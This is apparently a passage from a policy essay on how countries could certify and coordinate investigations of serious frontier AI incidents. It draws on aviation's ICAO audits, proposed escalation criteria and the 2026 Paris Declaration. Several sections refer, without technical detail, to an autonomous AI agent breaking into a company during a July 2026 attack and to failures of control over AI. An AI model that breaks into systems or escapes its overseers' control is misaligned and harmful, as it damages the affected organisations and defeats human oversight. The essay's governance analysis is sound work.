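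The IAIO would set standards, handle certification, offer optional monitoring and share information about emerging risks, but it wouldn't investigate incidents. Adding investigation to the certification standards would be easy in principle. A country would need an office with access to evidence, trained staff and some independence from the regulator that licensed the model. The IAIO's monitoring service could also become an international team that small countries call in after an incident. Most countries would probably benefit more from such a team than from a certificate, since few will ever have enough serious cases to keep six investigators in practice.

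However, cutting off a country's AI industry with the trade ban would be a disproportionate punishment for a botched inquiry, because the country might still regulate its developers well. FATF uses a grey list as well as a black list. An AI organisation could likewise publish a low rating for a country's investigators and require outside help on their next serious case, keeping trade restrictions for countries that refuse to investigate at all.

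No international organisation certifies countries to investigate frontier AI incidents. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, envisages a handful of major countries starting one and others joining for the sake of trade. Almost the reverse has happened since. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not. The statement urges UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of capability. It also asks for shared reporting of serious safety incidents, but it doesn't provide for certifying countries, trade sanctions or investigators.

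### What aviation audits measure

The closest working model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well countries oversee aviation and publishes the results. Trager and colleagues base the IAIO partly on it. ICAO can't ground an airline, but the FAA, the US aviation regulator, can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that country's oversight below ICAO standards. China and the EU have adopted related policies.

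ICAO audits countries in eight areas, and they do worst in accident investigation. In the mid-2020s, countries met on average a little over half of ICAO's requirements in that area, compared with roughly 70% across all areas.

Accident investigation is neglected partly because investigators are expensive and most countries rarely need them. Another reason may be that the FAA's programme checks how a country licenses crews, supervises airlines and keeps aircraft airworthy, but not how it investigates accidents. A government that fears losing flights to the United States has a strong reason to fix its licensing office and much less reason to train investigators. If AI certification depended mainly on licensing rules, as the IAIO's would, AI incident investigation could be just as neglected.

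ICAO's rules partly address the problem by letting a country delegate all or part of an inquiry to another country or a regional organisation. Countries connected to the aircraft, such as the one where it was designed, can also send representatives. The rules don't require certification, so a country can lead an investigation or accept a delegated one without a good audit score.

After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopia led the inquiry but had French investigators read the flight recorders. The US and French agencies later disagreed with parts of Ethiopia's final report and published their comments. Leading the inquiry would have put the United States in an awkward position, because the FAA had approved the aircraft. A system for investigating AI incidents could copy this arrangement at fairly low cost. A country could lead the investigation, have a foreign laboratory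 rerun the model, and let the developer's home country take part and publish any disagreements.

The comparison with aviation fails on location. An aircraft crashes in one place, and the country where it crashes usually leads the investigation. An AI model can malfunction in a data centre in one country while its developer is in a second and the people it harms are in many others, so AI needs a rule for when a national case becomes an international one.

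### When to call other countries

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no government with a usable rule for when to pass an incident from national to international handling. They propose a common set of criteria that would leave each country free to respond under its own laws. Gomez and Machado add, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that a trigger works only if it is clear what counts as an incident, including a pattern of smaller ones, and who has the necessary data at each stage.

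The Hugging Face attack shows why that condition matters. A trigger that depended on the developer's nationality couldn't have worked before July 20, because nobody knew whose models were responsible. A trigger based on an autonomous agent breaking into a company with offices in two countries could have worked on July 16, using only what Hugging Face had published. A trigger based on patterns would have needed one office to hold the reports on both the attack and the posts on the German wiki. The Commission eventually had both reports, but only because OpenAI chose to file them or believed it had to.

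The Future Society, a policy research organisation, makes the broader case in a 2026 report. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), the report argues that existing ways of sharing information about cross-border AI risks and responding to them are inadequate, and sets out six pillars of shared infrastructure. Machado, who worked on the escalation criteria, co-wrote the report. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes how the group had already gathered experts to discuss what institutions serious AI incidents would require. The general argument is hard to dispute after the summer of 2026, but it doesn't establish that a new body should investigate, because a shared alert system would be useful even if every inquiry stayed national.

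An alert system also needs much less agreement. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that a UN office for digital technology could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. The office couldn't compel a developer to answer, but it could keep a standard form for calls and a list of contacts in each country, which may be more useful than a treaty during a three-day attack.

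On November 9, nine countries and nine companies committed themselves to information sharing and early warning in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They also recognised the value of classifying incidents the same way and quickly sharing news of serious cyber incidents and failures of control over AI. They agreed only to explore whether a more formal cooperation mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). It does, but France, Japan and Britain signed it after staying off September's list, and so did OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The two companies at the centre of July's incident have therefore endorsed the kind of exchange they had to improvise at the time.

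### Would the leading AI countries accept an audit?

The obvious objection is that the United States and China would never let foreigners inspect how they investigate their own AI companies, and the recent record supports it. Neither country signed in September or November. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, acknowledged in the autumn that the US government opposes international AI rules because it thinks they would hold back innovation, though she promised to keep pressing for an agreement.

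Trager and colleagues take the objection seriously, observing that powerful countries broadly agree on what they want from aviation and nuclear inspections, but in AI each may suspect the others of using an inspector to learn its companies' secrets. Even the nuclear precedent exempts the leading countries, since inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons.

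They propose that the international body audit regulators, and monitor a company directly only if the company's home country asks it to. The national regulator would pass on evidence of its own competence but not the secrets it had learned. This works well for licensing, where an auditor can read the law and count the inspectors. It works less well for incident investigation because the error may lie in the company's own records, as it did at San Bruno. To find such an error, a foreign auditor would need the developer's raw logs, which the US and Chinese governments would refuse to share.

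The trade sanction doesn't solve this either, because the threat is weakest against the United States and China, where an audit would matter most. It might persuade a small country that wants to sell AI products abroad. But a ban on goods containing American AI would badly hurt the countries imposing it, because their own companies use American models. Other countries may depend less on Chinese AI, but China also has a large market at home.

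Governments have leverage over companies that sell in their markets. The European Commission has already demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic without asking the US government, because both sell in Europe. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it or restrict its model. These powers fall well short of auditing an American investigator, and the US government could retaliate or forbid a company to hand over certain files. But they already exist, and they give an outside authority some way to check an American company's account.

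Opinion in China may be less uniform than the missing signature suggests. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for coordinated incident reporting and joint response in a report whose contributors include people from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. They find especially clear gaps in learning from incidents and in cross-border information exchange and exercises. Their report doesn't represent any government's position, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the IAIO proposal, so it isn't an entirely independent endorsement. But the involvement of Chinese experts and companies makes a flat refusal look less certain.

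Joint exercises are also the most promising way around the secrecy problem. An international body could give investigators in every participating country the same staged incident, built on a small open model. Nobody would have to reveal a company's training methods or weights, and the results would still show which offices could find the cause. A government whose investigators did badly could claim that its real cases were different, but it would have a harder time justifying a refusal to take part.
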